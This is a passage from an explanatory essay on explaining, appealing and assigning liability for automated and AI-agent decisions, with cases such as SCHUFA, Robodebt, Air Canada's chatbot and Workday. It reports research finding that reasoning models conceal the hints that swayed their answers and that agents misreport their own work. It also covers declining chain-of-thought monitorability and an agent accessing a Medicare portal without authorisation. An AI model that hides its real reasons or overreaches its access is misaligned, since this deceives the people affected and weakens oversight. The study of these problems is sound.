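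The CJEU ruled that if an agency thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The court also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Under this ruling, SCHUFA, which withheld its factors and weights as trade secrets, could no longer do so simply by asserting that they were secret.

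This compromise is sensible in theory, but it is slow, and few people would persist for years over a €10 phone contract. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's answer, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers automated decisions, which after the SCHUFA ruling include a score that plays a determining role. If a credit officer genuinely weighs an agent's advice before refusing an applicant, that right may not help the applicant. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill this gap because it covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, including those made by a human. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

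The right has several limits:

- The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and systems for critical infrastructure don't count.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.
- She must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Other EU or national laws can restrict the right.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

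The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the article refers to what the affected person considers harmful, although a lender might still ask which fundamental right a refused van loan affects. The last condition has attracted more criticism. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right "lingers in the shadow" of its GDPR equivalent and may have little practical effect. That seems right for loans that software refuses alone, but too pessimistic for the many employers and lenders that keep a person in the process, whose applicants the GDPR is most likely to miss.

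The value of the right will depend on what counts as "clear and meaningful". A lender might write, "Our software recommended refusal because of a low score, and our credit officer agreed." This describes the software's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the van buyer would learn nothing about her payslip. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively, and this one would not. The CJEU's reading of "meaningful information" in CK's case supports a similar standard, and it would be odd to read "meaningful" less strictly because an employee had signed the letter.

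It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III don't apply to listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no lending system is legally high-risk and nobody can use Article 86.

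An applicant can reasonably argue that Article 86 was not postponed, because the European Parliament and Council listed the provisions they were postponing and did not include it. They also justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late, and a lender doesn't need a technical standard to explain a refusal. Until a court settles the matter, a cautious applicant should still rely on the GDPR where she can. She may not know to ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell her about the system is also postponed.

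### Explanations after the fact

With a table of points, a lender can explain exactly how a score was calculated. If the scoring company replaced the table with a language model that read bank statements and produced a number, nobody would have a formula to consult, and the lender would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, one constructed after the decision.

One way to construct an explanation is to change the inputs slightly and run the system again. For the points table, this would show that an extra £100 of monthly income adds 5 points and that paying off £100 of card debt adds 2.5, without anyone having to inspect the table. For a language model, the method gives only an approximation, because the model may respond differently on different runs, and a pattern that holds for small changes to one applicant's inputs may not hold for another applicant. The method also doesn't check whether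 the inputs are correct. It would correctly show that income strongly affected the van buyer's score, but it wouldn't reveal the blurred photograph.

Another way to get an explanation is to ask the agent. This takes little effort and produces fluent answers, but an agent's account of its work can differ from the records of that work, as Yang and colleagues found with coding agents. A lender that forwarded such an answer without checking it could easily breach the requirement to explain what the software actually did.

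Written reasoning looks more promising. Many current models generate a chain of thought, which works through the problem in steps before the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterward, this text can affect the answer because the model can use it while producing the answer. But the text may omit something that influenced the answer, or the answer may not depend on it. To test for this dependence, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it and checked whether the answer changed (cited in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did not determine it. They found that the effect of these changes varied considerably from task to task.

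Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from legibility, which is whether a human can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. For example, the explanation "Income too low for the loan requested" is legible to an applicant, but it would be unfaithful if the model had actually based its decision on her postcode.

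### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by influencing a model on purpose and checking whether its reasoning mentions the influence. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B, then repeat the question with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

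Chen and colleagues made this test well known in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 per cent. According to Young, the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so an applicant should not take a detailed explanation as a sign of an honest one. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model during training for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

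Developers have long since replaced both models. Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other models whose weights are free to download. He gave each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or 29 per cent of those with a hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

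These rates depend partly on the method used to classify responses. Young had earlier compared three methods on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is too large to result from the choice of method. Smaller differences could, so a comparison with Chen's figures is not enough to conclude that models in general have become more candid.

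Using a simple keyword search, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young thinks the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a company normally sends its customers the answer but not the reasoning, so they get the text that is less likely to mention what influenced the decision.

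A multiple-choice quiz is very different from a loan application, and a hint test detects only the influence that the researcher planted. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A lender therefore could not assume that a model that acknowledges one kind of influence would acknowledge another.

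Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are indirect. However, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the British government's pre-release tests of models and also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

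Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that keeps more information about a model's output in its reasoning, which improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. That would help somebody who wants to know what a model is about to do, but the reasoning might not give an applicant a full account of why the model refused her. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers should not make AI more capable at the expense of the ability to scrutinise it, and that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Lenders could support this by not buying such models for decisions they will have to explain.

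### People rationalise too

Human decision-makers also give reasons that were not their real ones. A loan officer who distrusts an applicant because of her accent may sincerely believe that he rejected her because of her card debt, and no one can inspect his brain to check. On this argument, it is unfair to demand faithful explanations from agents when loan officers have never had to prove that theirs are faithful. The demand could also harm applicants if it leads a lender to keep a prejudiced officer instead of using a more consistent agent.

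Courts can test the reasons that officials and managers give for their decisions. If a rejected candidate alleges discrimination, a court can compare the manager's stated reason with how he treated other candidates, read his emails, question him under oath, and punish him if he lies. Treating AI agents like people would therefore mean testing their explanations in the same way, but without the threat of punishment to keep them honest.

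The officer's prejudice affects only the applicants whose files he handles, while a fault in the lender's agent can affect every applicant, and each of them may receive the same reassuring letter.

A better reason for expecting more of agents is that they are much easier to test. A lender can run a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name through its agent overnight, but it can't ask an officer to forget the first application in a pair before deciding the second. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that is easy to produce, particularly from a company that chose the agent partly to save money. If the agent passes these tests and the officer's past decisions show a pattern of bias, the lender has good grounds for trusting the agent more than the officer, however poor the agent's written reasoning.

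### Justification and testing instead

If neither people nor agents report their reasons reliably, perhaps the law should stop requiring them. Under one proposal, a lender would have to justify each refusal using the facts it recorded and the rules it stated, and show by testing that its agent follows those rules. The lender would not have to explain what went on inside the software.

This would work well for the van buyer. The lender's rule is to average the income on three payslips, but it has only two legible payslips and an unsupported zero for the third. It therefore can't justify its decision, whether a formula, a language model or an employee entered the zero. Testing could have caught the error before she applied. The lender could take 1,000 past applications that its agent approved, blur one payslip in each, and run them again. If the agent now refused 300 of them, the lender would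 know that the agent mishandles unreadable pages, even without an explanation from it.

Tests can also find faults that no single explanation would reveal. If a lender's agent began requiring higher scores from applicants who photograph their payslips, it would truthfully tell each one it rejected that their score was too low. Submitting the same payslips once as photographs and once as uploaded files would reveal the difference.

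However, testers find only the faults they think to look for, and a good test result doesn't show that a particular decision was correct. An agent that decides 980 of 1,000 test applications correctly may still have wrongly refused the applicant who complains. Justifications can also be found after the decision. A lender with forty rules can usually find one that a refused applicant broke, so it should have to rely on the reasons it recorded when it refused her.

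The law sometimes has to consider what caused a decision, as well as whether it can be justified. An employer using an AI agent to choose among five well-qualified candidates could justify appointing any of them. But if it rejected one because of her race, the decision is unlawful, even if its rules allowed it to reject her for another reason. Paired tests would help to show whether race affects the agent's choices in general, but she would still want to know what happened in her own case, and the agent's written reasoning might be the only lead. An investigator should use that reasoning to guide the search for other evidence, without assuming it is true.

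A lender that has kept proper records can explain most refusals by telling the applicant which figures it used, where they came from, what rule it applied and how far short she fell. For example, it could tell a van buyer in one line of a letter, "Average monthly income £1,400, counting March as £0 because we could not read the page." She could then reply with a better photograph of the page.

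## Challenging and reversing a decision

A better photograph of the March payslip helps the van buyer only if somebody at the lender has to look at it and can change the result. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. It needs five things:

- Notice: she knows that the lender has made a decision about her, and on what grounds.
- Standing: the rules entitle her to complain, whether or not she is a customer.
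- A reviewer: she can reach someone who has the power to change the result.
- A deadline: she has enough time to complain, and the reviewer has to answer while the answer is still useful.
- A way to undo the effects: if the refusal has reached her credit file, somebody can remove it.

A gap in any one of these can make the others useless. For example, if a complaints officer agrees with her about the payslip but can't reopen a closed file, she still won't get the loan.

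### How Robodebt created a debt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people could challenge an automated decision in theory but seldom managed to in practice. The scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

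Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a yearly total. The program divided that total by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight. If that figure was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the program calculated a debt.

In a hypothetical example, a student has no job from July to December and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. From January to June she works full time for A$1,600 a fortnight and receives no benefit. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar. Over the tax year she earns 13 × A$1,600 = A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight.

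| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (800 − 100) × 0.5 = A$350 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Total overpayment | A$0 | 13 × 350 = A$4,550 |

She reported her earnings correctly and owes nothing, but the program finds a debt of A$4,550. The calculation would have been right for somebody whose earnings were steady all year. An expert witness to the Royal Commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

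### Winning an appeal without stopping the scheme

The false debt would have done less harm if the department had needed to prove it. The department asked recipients to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, and used the average if they didn't supply better evidence. Someone who got a letter in 2017 might have needed payslips from 2010, perhaps from a café that had since closed. The department could legally demand payroll records from employers, but it left most of that work to recipients, who couldn't.

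Some recipients appealed, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Decisions at that level were unpublished and bound the department only in the case at hand, so it could cancel a successful appellant's debt and keep using the same calculation for everyone else.

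The government had many other warnings about Robodebt. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry's final report. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. By the time the Federal Court ruled against it in 2019, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

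The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became part of a government scheme, but was startled by "the myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest". She also thought it remarkable how little interest anyone had taken in whether the scheme was legal.

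Robodebt victims and the government settled for A$1.2 billion in 2020, but lawyers reopened the compensation part of the settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the total debts it raised. In September, Parliament passed a law (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026) intended to exclude these payments from tax and income tests, so that the compensation doesn't reduce recipients' benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

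### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. More than three years later, Australia still has no such law. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), and in July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. Its main requirements are disclosure of where agencies use automation, human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review (Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill is still before parliament and is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

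Two narrower rules are further along. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials who commission new laws that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*. This is weak notice, because a person can't learn from a privacy policy that a program has just decided her case.

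Between April 2022 and July 2024, an automated system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers (Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025)). The law on cancellations had changed, but agencies had not updated the system.

The current dispute is about an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which has set the level of government funding for older people's home care since November 2025. A trained assessor gathers and enters the facts, but she can't change the result even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. According to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials formally decide each classification but must follow the method in the rules. A human therefore signs the decision but has none of the discretion that meaningful human involvement requires.

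In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he also found the department had failed to comply with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of business rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

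The department defends the tool as a way to share limited money consistently. The formula treats two people alike if their answers are alike, but the questions may not cover what makes one of them an urgent case. The tool repeatedly failed to detect how fast people with motor neurone disease were deteriorating, and the government had to create a separate priority pathway for them in June. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the algorithm, but it stalled in August when the government moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite. The government expects to open a narrower review route, for exceptional circumstances, in January 2027.

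### How often appeals succeed

The aged-care tool provides some of the few recent figures on appeals against an algorithm. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole financial year before. By early June, the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
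|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed or set aside the decision | 132 | 22% |
| Reviewer affirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Other or unspecified | 65 | 11% |

Applicants won 132 (59 per cent) of the 224 reviews in which the reviewer either affirmed or changed the decision. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so this figure is not the error rate for all the tool's classifications, which the Ombudsman did not establish. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some of these applicants may have received a new assessment, while others may have died or given up.

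Appeals were very rare before the new tool. In 2024–25, the department completed more than 200,000 assessments and received 170 requests, fewer than one for every thousand assessments. Publicity may explain part of the later increase, but a low number of appeals is not good evidence that people were satisfied, because an older person who needs help to wash is poorly placed to pursue a legal dispute.

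### What an AI agent would change

Robodebt calculated debts with a division and a comparison, and ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the aged-care tool as a rules-based algorithm. Neither program chooses its own steps as an AI agent does. An agent could have avoided Robodebt's error by noticing that the student's job began in January, or by asking the employer for payroll records. The department made recipients do this work, but an agent could do it at low cost.

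The agent would still have worked for officials who wanted savings and ignored legal advice. If they had told it to accept averages as proof, it could have written to the same recipients and also answered their objections. A recipient who spent an hour arguing with a fluent and patient program might well have agreed to repay money she didn't owe. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that automation can produce many inaccurate decisions quickly, and using an agent doesn't remove that risk.

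Agents could make it harder for people to challenge errors together. Robodebt used the same faulty method on everyone, so one court ruling could discredit it. An agent might average one person's income, estimate another's from a single payslip and misread a third person's bank statement. Each recipient would have to show what went wrong in their own case, and lawyers would need thousands of activity logs to find a pattern.

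### What the public can see of appeals

Developers say a good deal about what their agents can do but very little about how to challenge an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public documents about systems that take actions: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. The sample is not representative because it includes only documents with enough detail to study.

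One researcher coded each document for several functions, marking a function "present" only when there was explicit evidence of it and "partial" when the document described a mechanism but left its role vague. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because it doesn't repair anything outside the system. A feedback form counted as clear contestability only if the document also described a route to review.

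| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(The rows for pauses and recovery each omit one document to which the function did not apply.)

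Thirty documents in Shi and DiFranzo's sample clearly showed that an agent's actions could affect people other than its user. Shi and DiFranzo report that these documents rarely gave those people notice, standing or a way to challenge the action. They did not code notice and standing separately, so the evidence on these is less precise. Only one document in the whole sample clearly described contestability, and it was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, with no working agent.

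A single coder made all these judgments, and nobody has published a check of whether a second coder would agree. The choice of documents also explains part of the result, since researchers introducing a coding agent have little reason to describe a complaints process in their paper. Shi and DiFranzo accept that companies may have controls they don't publish, but outsiders can't use an appeals route they don't know about.

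### Appeals against a chain of actions

An appeal usually concerns one decision by one organisation that already deals with the person complaining. Decisions made by agents often don't fit this pattern. Shi and DiFranzo use airline bookings as an illustration. In an invented example of a family trip, a man asks his AI assistant to move four seats to a cheaper day. The assistant finds a flight, cancels the old seats, then discovers that the new flight has only three left. It books those three and sends the hotel the new dates. His sister learns that she has no seat when she tries to check in.

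Each step may have been within the airline's rules and the brother's authority as the person who made the booking. The harm came from their order, because the assistant gave up four seats before securing four others. A reviewer who looked only at the cancellation would find nothing wrong with it, so the sister needs somebody to examine the whole sequence.

A challenge may come too late to reverse an agent's decision. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight booking, the airline may have sold her seat by the time she challenges the cancellation, and restoring her booking would take the seat from someone else. It is also too late to fully reverse the harm when an agent has sent a confidential email or published false claims about someone, because the deployer can delete its own copy but other people have already read theirs.

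Finally, she has no contract with the assistant's developer and never gave the assistant instructions. The developer's complaints page may ask for an account number that only her brother has. Organisations can be in the same position. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Australian government was planning an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Being a customer is a poor test of who may complain, because an agent can also affect people and organisations that are not customers.

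Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that the affected person can quote. She would see the action that involved her, the authority for it, the company responsible and how to get it corrected, without seeing her brother's other messages. This would solve much of the problem of notice and standing if the company had to accept complaints from people who are not its customers. Even a decentralised system for resolving disputes would need someone with the power to get her a seat.

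### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is a delay before an action that is hard to reverse. If the Australian government had waited 60 days before collecting the student's A$4,550, and borrowing cost it 5 per cent a year, the delay would have cost about A$37. The student could have used that time to find her payslips, as long as the letter showed her how the program had calculated the debt. The pause should apply only to decisions that take something away, because delay harms people who need something urgently. Australians were already waiting an average of 53.5 days for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, and a compulsory pause before approving care would delay it further.

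Staged approval lets an agent work freely up to a consequential step and then requires a person's consent. An airline's agent might make 10,000 changes a day, 500 of them cancellations. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking every change would take 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 full-time employees, while checking only the cancellations would take 25 hours. Shi and DiFranzo want the approval request to show the exact effect, such as which travellers would lose their seats.

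Rollback restores an earlier state. It is easy for a document or software if the system keeps old versions, but it often can't undo effects outside that system. Shi and DiFranzo recommend working out before deployment which actions an organisation can reverse, which it can only compensate for, and which it can neither reverse nor compensate for, and checking the last kind most carefully. An airline could hold passengers' old seats until it had confirmed their new ones, but it would then fly with some of the old seats empty. Correcting old errors can take an enormous amount of work. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, unlawfully divided people's income between fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020, a practice separate from Robodebt. According to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*, the Ombudsman had to hold a second investigation into how agencies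 were dealing with the affected debts.

Individual appeals also leave most errors in place. If an agent gets 2,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong and 1% of the people affected appeal, 1,980 people will still have the wrong decision even if every appeal succeeds. Collective complaints address this by challenging the fault behind the errors. The Robodebt class actions, which began in 2019, eventually reached about 125,000 people but took almost seven years. The latest settlement alone includes up to A$13.5 million in legal costs.

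It would be quicker if a tribunal or ombudsman that found a fault in one case could order the organisation to find and correct every decision the fault affected. The stalled aged-care bill would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong, but each person would still have to ask. Automatic correction costs more because the organisation has to rerun old cases, and some of the original decisions may turn out to have been too generous. A sensible rule would let people keep what they had received in good faith, so that one person's successful appeal didn't leave another with a debt.

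## Who pays for the harm

A fresh assessment might get the van buyer her loan, but it would not repay the £900 she lost (in this version of the example) while she had no van to work from. To recover the money, she needs to find someone with a legal duty to pay it. People harmed by software usually try one of four routes:

| Route | What a claimant generally has to show | The van buyer's difficulty |
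|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused her loss | Many courts are reluctant to award lost earnings when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged |
| A principal's liability | Someone acting on the defendant's behalf wronged her | Software read her payslip |
| Product liability | A defective product caused certain kinds of harm, even if nobody was careless | Lost earnings from a refused loan are not normally one of those kinds |
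| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to her | The lender never agreed to lend to her |

Her best claim may be under data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept, entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and holding a false income figure could be a breach. None of these routes requires her to show who is morally to blame, so somebody may have to pay even where philosophers see a responsibility gap.

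### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. For example, an estate agent sells a house for its owner. The owner is bound by what the agent does with her authority and may have to pay for harm the agent causes. The agent can also be liable to the people he wrongs.

Software can't be an agent under agency law, because it is not a legal person and cannot agree to anything. Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the threat of liability can't deter software. They also point out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model trainer, a hosting company, an application developer and a user all shape what an AI agent does. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Christina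 Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing agents but fit none of agency law's existing categories.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law as a source of ideas and does not propose applying it directly. Under that law, a principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its software less. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the loan case, the lender could have tested the agent on a blurred photograph, and the developer could have stopped it from entering zero for an unreadable page. Both could presumably pay £900. The junior employee who switched the agent on could neither redesign it nor easily compensate everyone it refused.

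Agency law is more helpful on when a company should pay. Kolt draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow. It makes a principal liable for wrongs the principal authorised or later approved, and for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for software would let a court examine the deployer's choices without deciding whether the software was at fault. The person who ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, would have to justify supervising it so little.

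Kolt is less sure about the Restatement's requirement that the harm be foreseeable. Agents are hard to predict, so the requirement could defeat many claims. He is also concerned that if courts held a purpose-built lending agent to a higher standard than a general assistant, large developers might sell only general assistants and leave lending agents to smaller companies with less money to make them safe. Courts could probably avoid this by setting the standard according to the task, so that any agent that assesses loans would have to do it competently.

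### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and that those who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page where the airline ruled out reductions after travel. Moffatt booked two full-price flights, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months trying to get the money. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

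In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the advice, since employers are commonly responsible for what their staff tell customers.

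Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless statements. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

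Moffatt claimed $880 but received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because the tribunal added taxes and charges to the bereavement fare. The tribunal also made two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour. Its own fare figures give damages of $670.88.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is weaker legal authority than its fame suggests. In a message to other academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal found the airline careless without evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline supplied none. A company that could show thorough testing might do better. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a suitable clause would have protected it.

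### Workday and the job applicants

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, an American company, and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination.

American anti-discrimination laws mostly apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent when they handed it part of their hiring. The usual objection to treating software as an agent doesn't apply, because the alleged agent is Workday itself, a legal person with money.

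In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed this theory to proceed. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that she accepted that Workday had plausibly taken part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She reasoned that the maker of a spreadsheet, by contrast, would not be an agent if an employer used it to sort workers by date of birth. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes her concern that Workday's position would let companies escape liability by handing hiring decisions over to artificial intelligence.

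Chang argues that employers control Workday's software as a principal controls an agent, even though they can't see inside it. On Chang's reading, the law requires only a right of control, even if the principal seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. For tools that only recommend, Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation. This resembles the CJEU's reasoning about credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

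The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim of age discrimination, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026, she also let claims under California's employment law proceed, although many of the applicants live outside the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports her view that the law can make an employer's agent directly liable for its own discrimination. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

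Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse group status for the other claims. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers made the decisions, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was anyone's agent. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail whether a person or software reads them, so that comparison proves little without the rejection rates for both sets of employers.

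Workday's point about judging each job separately is stronger, and Chang's test partly supports it. If a supplier becomes an agent only when recruiters rubber-stamp its recommendations, someone has to find out whether they did, and the answer may differ between two managers in the same company. The applicants can reply that they are challenging the scoring, which applied to all of them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

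If Workday loses, its contracts may still determine who pays. Chang expects suppliers and employers to divide the cost through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. However they divide it, applicants gain because they can sue one supplier instead of hundreds of employers. Some lawmakers have acted before the courts have ruled. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that California's 2025 employment regulations count someone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system as an agent, and that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

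### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, and therefore AI agents, whether people download them or use them online. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

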